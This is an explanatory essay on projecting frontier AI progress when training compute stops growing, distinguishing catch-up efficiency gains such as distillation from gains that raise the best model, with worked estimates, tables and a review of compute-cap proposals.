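# Projecting frontier AI progress when training compute stops growing and catch-up gains are excluded

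## Effective compute, algorithmic progress and flat compute

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find algorithms, data and training methods that get more out of the same power. Both trends have continued for more than a decade, and forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability usually extend both. To project what happens when one stops, a forecaster first has to separate their effects.

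If the largest training run stayed at today's size, how much better would the best model be in five years? As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, was xAI's training of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If runs kept growing 5× a year, Epoch's trend since 2020, the largest run in five years would be about 3,000 times larger. If they stopped growing, every improvement would have to come from making better use of the same number of operations.

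### From training compute to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

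Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that link these quantities to performance. A standard one is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is a floor that scaling cannot remove, and the other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data. The exponents are small. If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters would halve its parameter term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Each step adds ten times as many parameters as the one before and removes half as much error, which is why people in this field think in powers of ten.

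Effective compute is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, which accounts for better methods. Suppose the methods of a reference year need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a newer method needs only 2 × 10²⁴. A is then 5. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method has an effective compute of A × C = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much the reference-year methods would need to do equally well. Algorithmic progress is the growth of A over time. Epoch AI uses the same definition in an essay but prefers the term "software progress", because much of the growth may come from better data.

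The example holds only if a method that cuts the compute needed for an old result by a factor of five also improves a frontier run as much as five times the compute would. This may not be true, so catch-up gains, which only reduce the compute needed for a capability that some model already has, must be distinguished from frontier-advancing gains, which raise the best capability that a frontier-sized run can reach.

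### Converting and adding growth rates

Sources report growth as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time. A yearly factor f equals log₁₀ f OOMs a year, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / log₁₀ f. All the rates below except the 3× come from the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| What grows | Yearly factor | OOMs a year | Doubling time |
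|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Algorithmic progress, as commonly quoted | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the logarithms of their growth rates add. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs. If compute stops growing, 0.48 OOMs a year remain, a little over 40% of the original growth in OOMs. Discounts on algorithmic progress also apply to the logarithm, so halving a 3× annual rate gives √3, or about 1.7× a year, not 1.5×.

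### Where the 3× a year comes from

The usual source is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It fits a scaling law to the perplexity of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on two collections of Wikipedia text and the older Penn Treebank benchmark. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. In the scaling law, N and D are each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with publication date. Since C is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

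Their preferred fit has a median doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Pooling the ten best of the roughly 90 specifications they tried gives a median of 7.8 months, or 2.9× a year, so "3× a year" is a fair rounding, though the estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI lists a later recalculation with updated data that keeps the central value but widens the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

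If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress over that period was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, which accounts for six of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of total growth in effective compute. Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000× in their data, partly because early researchers never trained the old designs with large amounts of compute. They also warn that some innovations help only at large scale and others only at small scale.

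The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards, including the reasoning training that now matters so much. It combines gains from better data with gains from better algorithms. Because bigger runs and better methods tended to arrive at the same time, their effects are hard to separate statistically.

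Progress was also uneven. The transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all current language models are based on, gave the same gain as using about 7× more compute (95% interval 3.3× to 46×), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A five-year window may or may not include a comparable invention.

Despite these faults, 3× a year is a sensible historical starting point, though most later estimates are higher and researchers dispute them. Over five years it compounds to 243×, against about 760,000× if physical compute also kept growing at 5× a year. Both totals are simple arithmetic, not forecasts from any source. The 243× figure holds only if the full 3× rate continues after physical compute stops growing and all of it advances the frontier, and both conditions are in doubt.

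### Four things that people call flat compute

A forecast also depends on what has stopped growing, because "flat compute" can mean any of four scenarios that leave researchers with very different resources.

| Scenario | Final training run | Compute for experiments | World's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the final run | Fixed | Free to grow | Free to grow |
| Cap on experiments as well | Fixed | Fixed | Free to grow, for serving customers |
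| Frozen chip stock | Can grow only by taking a larger share or more time | Competes for the same chips | Fixed |
| Flat spending | Grows as chips get cheaper | Grows as chips get cheaper | Grows |

A cap on the final training run would still leave room for much of a lab's research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A lab under such a cap could keep testing ideas at any scale below the cap that its chips allowed.

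Freezing compute for experiments too would also affect the work researchers do to find better algorithms. The closest current proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check this, and then shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. If a lab's total compute triples every year, 15% of it triples too, so after the initial drop, the cap would keep research compute flat only if the total also stopped growing.

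In a working paper, some two dozen academics describe freezing the stock of training chips, an idea that two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, discuss in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make chips that can only run existing models, and none that can train new frontier models. The largest training run could still grow a long way during the freeze, because labs could devote more of the training-capable chips already in data centres to it. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, that whole fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, some thirty times the compute of the Grok 4 run. No lab would commit its whole fleet to one run, as that would leave nothing for customers or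 experiments.

Flat spending is the mildest scenario. If the price of the largest training system stops rising, its compute still grows because each dollar buys more. At Epoch's current estimate of 1.49× a year, a constant budget buys about seven times as much compute after five years. That is far below 3,000× but well above zero growth, so projections for a true freeze and for flat budgets are not interchangeable.

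### Why growth might slow

Larger compute projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI estimated the delays using figures up to mid-2025. A lab can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes around half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the lab needs a new chip factory, which takes four or five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Because returns are uncertain, investors would rather fund one expansion, check the revenue and then decide on the next than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. As projects grow, each of these decisions comes later. At the time of the analysis, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the estimated delays it would do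 so around 2035.

OpenAI has not behaved that way so far. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But the argument is about later, larger increases in a lab's total stock of compute. Even if that stock stops growing, a lab can keep enlarging its final training run for a while by giving it a larger share of the chips.

Growth in training compute has relied partly on sources that can run out. Training compute has grown by 0.70 OOMs a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by 0.40. These figures cover different periods, so the gap is only approximate, but something other than chip production must account for it. Longer training runs explain part of the gap. Epoch AI finds that runs lengthen by 1.4× a year and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, the length beyond which it no longer makes economic sense to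 extend them. The leading labs have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of those chips, their compute growth depends on total chip production.

Money may run short first. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, tracks the largest training systems from the roughly 24,000 chips behind GPT-4 in 2022 to the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Raw compute grows about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55× a year, while the cost of a system rises 2.35× a year. If the cost trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov takes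 to be 1.4× a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold scale-up of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

The 22-year estimate depends heavily on the 1.4× figure. With Epoch's newer figure of 1.49×, the wait is 19 years. A commenter who modelled chip production and hardware improvement separately got 1.56×, which shortens it to 17. Chipmakers could also cut their profit margins, but Nesov estimates that this would save less than three years, and the slowdown remains under all of these corrections.

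Developers might also slow down on purpose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for legislation to that end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. The delay resembles a cap on the final run, on a small scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A perplexity limit restricts how good a model may be, whether the improvement comes from better algorithms or bigger runs. In the notation above, it caps A × C, while flat compute holds only C constant.

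### Spending and compute in late 2026

For now, capital spending is still rising. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are on course to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. That is about three times what they spent in 2024, and Alphabet expects another significant rise in 2027.

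Even so, the companies show signs of financial strain. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet is looking to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's finance chief, meanwhile, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply.

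Growth in training runs is harder to observe than growth in chip capacity. Epoch's estimate of 5× a year is a trend fitted to the period since 2020, so it is weak evidence about the past twelve months. Grok 4, from mid-2025, was still the largest known run a year later, but labs often do not reveal how much compute they use. New flagship models also do not always need more compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17× over 2024 and 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Because capacity is growing this fast, and Washington and Beijing have so far been unwilling to slow AI by regulation, flat compute in any of its four senses remains hypothetical.

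## Catch-up gains and frontier-advancing gains

While the largest training runs keep growing, forecasters don't need to separate catch-up gains from frontier-advancing gains, because next year's best model will come from a bigger run anyway. Once the largest run stops growing, the difference matters a great deal, because catch-up gains alone would not improve the best model.

### Two measurements of one curve

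Let fₜ(C) be the highest capability, on some agreed scale, that a developer can reach in year t with training compute C. Plotted against compute, fₜ(C) is a rising curve, and better methods move it.

To measure a catch-up gain, hold capability fixed. Pick a level p that some model has already reached, and let Cₜ(p) be the least compute that reaches it in year t. The catch-up gain from year 0 to year 1 is

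C₀(p) / C₁(p)

The fall from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example of effective compute is a catch-up gain of 5×.

To measure a frontier-advancing gain, hold compute fixed at C*, the size of the largest run. The gain is the rise in capability from f₀(C*) to f₁(C*). To compare it with a catch-up gain, convert it into compute by asking how much last year's methods would have needed to do as well as this year's largest run:

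C₀(f₁(C*)) / C*

Catch-up gains are much easier to observe than frontier-advancing gains. A researcher needs only a list of models with their scores and estimated training compute. To convert a frontier-advancing gain into compute, the researcher has to extrapolate a scaling law to a hypothetical run that used last year's methods but was larger than any run at the time.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the two effects the access effect and the performance effect. They measure investment in dollars, so cheaper chips count as well as better algorithms. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop in cost moves the curve on the graph to the left. Because the curve rises, moving it left also moves it up, so a developer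 who still had $1,000 to spend could train a better classifier.

The two gains are equal if each innovation multiplies the value of compute by a factor that does not depend on scale. In effective-compute notation, fₜ(C) = F(Aₜ × C), where F is a fixed rising function and Aₜ is the efficiency factor. Reaching level p then takes F⁻¹(p) / Aₜ compute, so the catch-up gain is A₁/A₀ for every p. This year's largest run reaches F(A₁ × C*), and last year's methods would have needed (A₁/A₀) × C* compute to match it, so the frontier-advancing gain is also A₁/A₀. The estimate of 3× a year from Ho and colleagues relies on this assumption, since their efficiency factor does not vary with model size.

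Catch-up gains occur without frontier-advancing gains if only the lower part of the curve moves. In the made-up example below, a model scores 10 points more for every tenfold increase in compute, and the largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training compute | Score before | After a general 10× improvement | After imitation of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 60 | 60 |
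| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 70 | 60 |

In both of the last two columns, reaching a score of 50 or 60 takes a tenth as much training compute as before, so measured catch-up gains would be the same 10×. But the best model's score rises by 10 points in one column and stays the same in the other.

The surviving fraction is the share of a quoted rate of progress, counted in orders of magnitude, that still raises the frontier when compute is flat. It is 1 for a general improvement and 0 for imitation. It can exceed 1 because some methods help large runs more than small ones.

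Pilz and colleagues start from assumptions under which the two effects occur together. In their formal model, better algorithms improve performance at every compute budget, and developers have access only to the capabilities of models they train themselves. They later relax the second assumption, which is right because developers now routinely use other people's models to train their own.

### Where catch-up gains come from

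The clearest example is distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the word that came next in a text. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. For a sentence that starts "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", the teacher might give high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "story" and "world". The student therefore learns more from each sentence than it would from the next word alone.

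Many people now also use "distillation" to mean training on text written by a stronger model, which is a form of synthetic data. Access to a chatbot is enough for this, because it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax alone may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

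Developers also copy methods. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work out from public hints how a rival's model works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it. Their system scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute.

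Copying a method does not move the curve, because the leader could already use it, but it does change the data on released models. A leader often applies a new method first in its largest run, and others then apply it in smaller ones. The data will then show a sharp fall in the compute needed for a given capability, even if the leader could have trained the smaller models itself as soon as it had the method.

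Labs can also catch up faster just by knowing that something is possible. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several labs produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI compares the effect of knowing it can be done to the breaking of the four-minute mile. Once one lab has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile and can skip some dead ends.

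Finally, the first model to reach a capability level may have wasted compute. Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as the methods of that year required. A more careful rival that matches the result a year later with the same methods will appear to have made a 5× efficiency gain. This probably happens, since the models trained with the most compute are not always the best, and Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

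Labs with little compute might keep up by copying, by learning from stronger models' outputs, or by inventing new methods of their own. Epoch AI thinks only invention could take them past the frontier, but it doubts that they invent faster than richer labs, which can run more experiments and pay higher salaries.

### How much distillation saves

An early success was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Training took eight GPUs about 90 hours. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, which took 1,024 GPUs a day, or 34 times as many GPU-hours. That ratio overstates what distillation saved, since RoBERTa was a better model and DistilBERT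 started from a copy of half of BERT's layers. The 90 hours also exclude the compute used to train BERT.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides more recent evidence. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models on them, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1's help, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on AIME (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

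| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

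Distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin at the same model size, and even the 7-billion-parameter student scored higher on AIME than the much larger model trained without a teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives DeepSeek's averages over four tests as 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning. It reports a much smaller gap in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, 60.71 against 58.91.

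Part of the explanation may be that a student can learn things from a teacher that it would not have discovered alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It concluded that the base model's reasoning ability limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, while distillation added new ways of reasoning from the teacher. This helps followers but not the lab with the best model, which has no stronger teacher to learn from.

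None of the students in the table matched R1 on any of the three tests. They came closest on MATH, where the 7-billion-parameter student reached 95% of R1's score, compared with only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. The apparent saving also depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude.

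Epoch AI guesses that the saving from distillation is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the recipe, so it contributed at most 6×. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and it doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

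All these savings depend on not counting the compute used to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it is counted. The study trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. Distillation beat ordinary training only if a suitable teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that rises with the size of the student. When the teacher's training was also counted, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. The paper points out that the opposite result would have been odd, since it would mean that training a second model and learning from it beats training directly on the data.

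A better teacher didn't always help, either. Past a certain point, the student could no longer imitate the teacher well, and the student's loss got worse. Distillation is therefore the wrong tool for a developer who has no teacher and wants to build the best possible model from a fixed amount of compute.

The compute attributed to a distilled model depends partly on convention. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba distilled six of its Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, from two larger teacher models. An estimate of catch-up that uses only each small model's own training compute leaves out the teachers' compute. That is reasonable when asking who else can now train such a model, but the estimate is little help in judging what the largest run can achieve.

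### Saturation under a training cap

A developer can make catch-up gains only while there are better models to copy. Under a limit on training compute, developers far below the frontier still have many such models, so they can keep making these gains.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their draft agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The largest legal run would be 500 times (2.7 orders of magnitude) smaller than the largest known run, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

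If methods keep improving, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will eventually match one of 5 × 10²⁶. The time this takes is the compute gap divided by the yearly catch-up gain, both in orders of magnitude. The table uses the traditional 3× a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) and 20× a year (1.30), which is within the range of estimates for recent models. The middle row is based on the assumptions that Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving from distillation means 5× and that developers can get it once, at the start.

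| Assumed catch-up gain | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches a 5 × 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.7 |
| 5× at once, then 3× a year | 4.2 |
| 20× a year | 2.1 |

Until then, developers would release steadily better models, and a chart of the best newly trained model would show rapid progress. But the best model in the world would still be one trained before the cap, improved only by whatever 10²³ FLOP of extra training could add. At 3× a year, this would last more than five years.

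After the gap closes, developers can improve their models only through gains that would have helped at the frontier all along. Suppose catch-up gains are 20× a year and frontier-advancing gains are 3×. The capped developers match the old frontier after 2.1 years. In the remaining 2.9 years of a five-year forecast, they improve on it by the equivalent of a 25-fold increase in compute. A forecaster who extended the 20× rate for all five years would predict a 6,400-fold improvement over the old frontier. The two forecasts are identical for the first two years, so forecasters could not use early data under a cap to choose between them.

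The change of pace would probably be less abrupt than this. A student model gains less from a teacher that is only slightly better, so catch-up should slow as the gap narrows. Some skills would also saturate before others. The models distilled from R1 were already close to it on MATH but well behind on harder mathematics and science. The 500× gap is also only a rough figure, since the largest known run was probably inefficient. If a well-run project could have produced the same model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the capped developers would need 4.2 years at 3× a year instead of 5.7.

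Pilz and colleagues describe a related kind of saturation, in which the task itself limits progress. Classifiers for handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders have almost nothing to gain from better methods, while smaller developers can keep closing in on them. Under a training cap, the limit is instead the best existing model, and developers can exceed it with a new idea.

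MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that improves frontier AI, including the search for such ideas, because a limit on compute alone lets capabilities grow through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms improve 3× a year, the size at which inspectors have to start watching a computing cluster would also have to fall by two-thirds every year. The calculation above therefore applies only if their compute cap is adopted without the research ban, or if the ban fails.

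Distillation would be hard to stop with a limit on compute. R1's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. By the C ≈ 6ND rule, one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP below which the agreement would not require approval. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would close this route. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which discusses a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, counts compute this way. Under that rule, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out learning from any model trained with more compute than the cap, so developers would have to close the whole gap with better methods.

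### How catching up can help the leader

The distinction between catch-up gains and frontier-advancing gains is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Leading labs also use cheap models, and they train new models partly on data from their old ones. A forecast that excluded every gain labeled "distillation" would therefore be too pessimistic.

Models that take less compute to run free up compute for research. Suppose a lab uses half its compute to serve customers and half for experiments. If distillation lets it serve the same customers with a fifth of the compute, the share available for experiments rises from 50% to 90%. More efficient training also helps. If a test that used to need 10²³ FLOP now needs 10²², the lab can run ten tests with the same compute instead of one. More efficient training would still help if a regulator fixed the compute for experiments, but the lab could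 then no longer move compute saved on customers into research.

Still, these savings do not improve the best model directly. They help researchers search for methods that might, but ten times as many experiments will probably not yield ten times as many discoveries. Small experiments can also miss methods that help only in large runs. A forecast should count the freed compute as a faster rate of research, without also adding the full catch-up gain to the frontier.

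Training the next model on data from the last one has a more direct effect, because a student can outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters did better than its 8-billion-parameter teacher on a set of logic puzzles. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) shows that weaker models can help train stronger ones during pre-training. In one experiment, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter teacher did. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar method for image models, in which the new model learns from a weaker teacher early in training until it outperforms that teacher.

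So an old model can reduce the compute needed to train a better one, and a leading lab always has an old model. But these experiments are far smaller than frontier runs. The longest training runs in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* used 300 billion tokens, and the logic puzzles are a narrow test.

Results on distillation suggest a limit to this kind of recycling. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model never beats a model of the same size trained normally on the student's and teacher's combined compute. If the same is true of a chain of models, each teaching the next, then n runs of equal size are worth at most one run n times as large. A lab that repeated today's largest run every year for five years would have made six runs, including today's, worth at most 6×, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress at 3× a year would add 2.4 orders of magnitude over the same period.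 The benefit also shrinks with each repetition, since the second run doubles the total and the tenth adds only 11%. This extrapolates from experiments with single teachers and small models, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The limit does not apply when something other than the teacher supplies new information. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, but given 64 attempts it solves 90.0% at least once. If a program can check the answers, a lab can keep the correct solutions, including rare ones, and train the next model on them. The new model may then reliably solve problems that the old one solved only occasionally. If the lab already has the best model, this is a frontier-advancing gain. The method requires compute for all those attempts, and it works best in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek's researchers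 expect that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Labs that are catching up sometimes develop methods that leading labs can use. DeepSeek, with much less compute than OpenAI, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running and a more efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning. It published both, and Epoch AI notes that leading labs read such work and can copy it. If a method like this also works in the largest runs, it advances the frontier. That gain comes from the new method and would have occurred even if its inventors had never matched an older model.

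The leader gains almost nothing from the remaining sources of catch-up. It already has the methods that others are copying from it, and it does not need a rival to show that its own model is possible. Compressing its best model into a smaller one saves money but does not improve the best model. Reducing waste is the one partial exception, because the leader can waste compute too. If its largest run used five times as much compute as it needed, a run of the same size without that waste would have five times the effective compute, a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The lab can make that gain only once, so a forecaster who converts it into a yearly rate will wrongly count it again each year.

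## Rates measured at a fixed level of capability

Published rates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to about 60× a year. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to 243× and the higher rate to nearly 800 million×. The two rates cover different years and stages of training, which explains part of the gap. The higher rate also measures only catch-up gains.

### A line through the cheapest models

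The simplest way to measure catch-up is to pick a score on some test and list every model that has reached it, with its release date and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The line slopes downward, and its steepness is the rate of progress in orders of magnitude a year.

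The 60× figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher applied this method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few entries, and kept only the estimates that Epoch rates as confident or likely. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which was an average of ten tests at the time. He fitted a separate line for each capability level, at five-point intervals on the index.

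| Score to reach | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgment, with zero weight for the three highest scores, where only two models define each line. That average is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

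The weighted average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, without which the same weights give about 25×. That line covers less than seven months and begins with Grok 3, which xAI released about a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that Claude reached the same level with much less compute, but as Scher points out, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The median is the better summary, but it drops to 13× with only the most reliable compute estimates and rises to 70× with all of them.

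After considering other research, Scher believes catch-up progress is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and scored higher. At 57× a year, an elevenfold reduction in training compute should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend.

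This is a favourable pair, however. The newer model is one of the six that Alibaba distilled from larger teachers, and it reasons at length before answering. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates the cost at roughly $38, compared with $3.40. But distillation and reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the two base models were also close in ability before any of this later training.

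Scher published the study on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that two models drove the result, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both have a reputation for making up for poor methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16×, the weighted average fell to 44×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. But the commenter still thought the method was unreliable because its answers range from 2× to 30,000× depending on the score chosen. The only good reply I see in the exchange is Scher's point that even the low answers mostly exceed 3×.

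The commenter suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is hard to do with public data because the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini rarely disclose their training compute. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and may have needed less compute, but Scher had to leave it out for lack of a good compute estimate.

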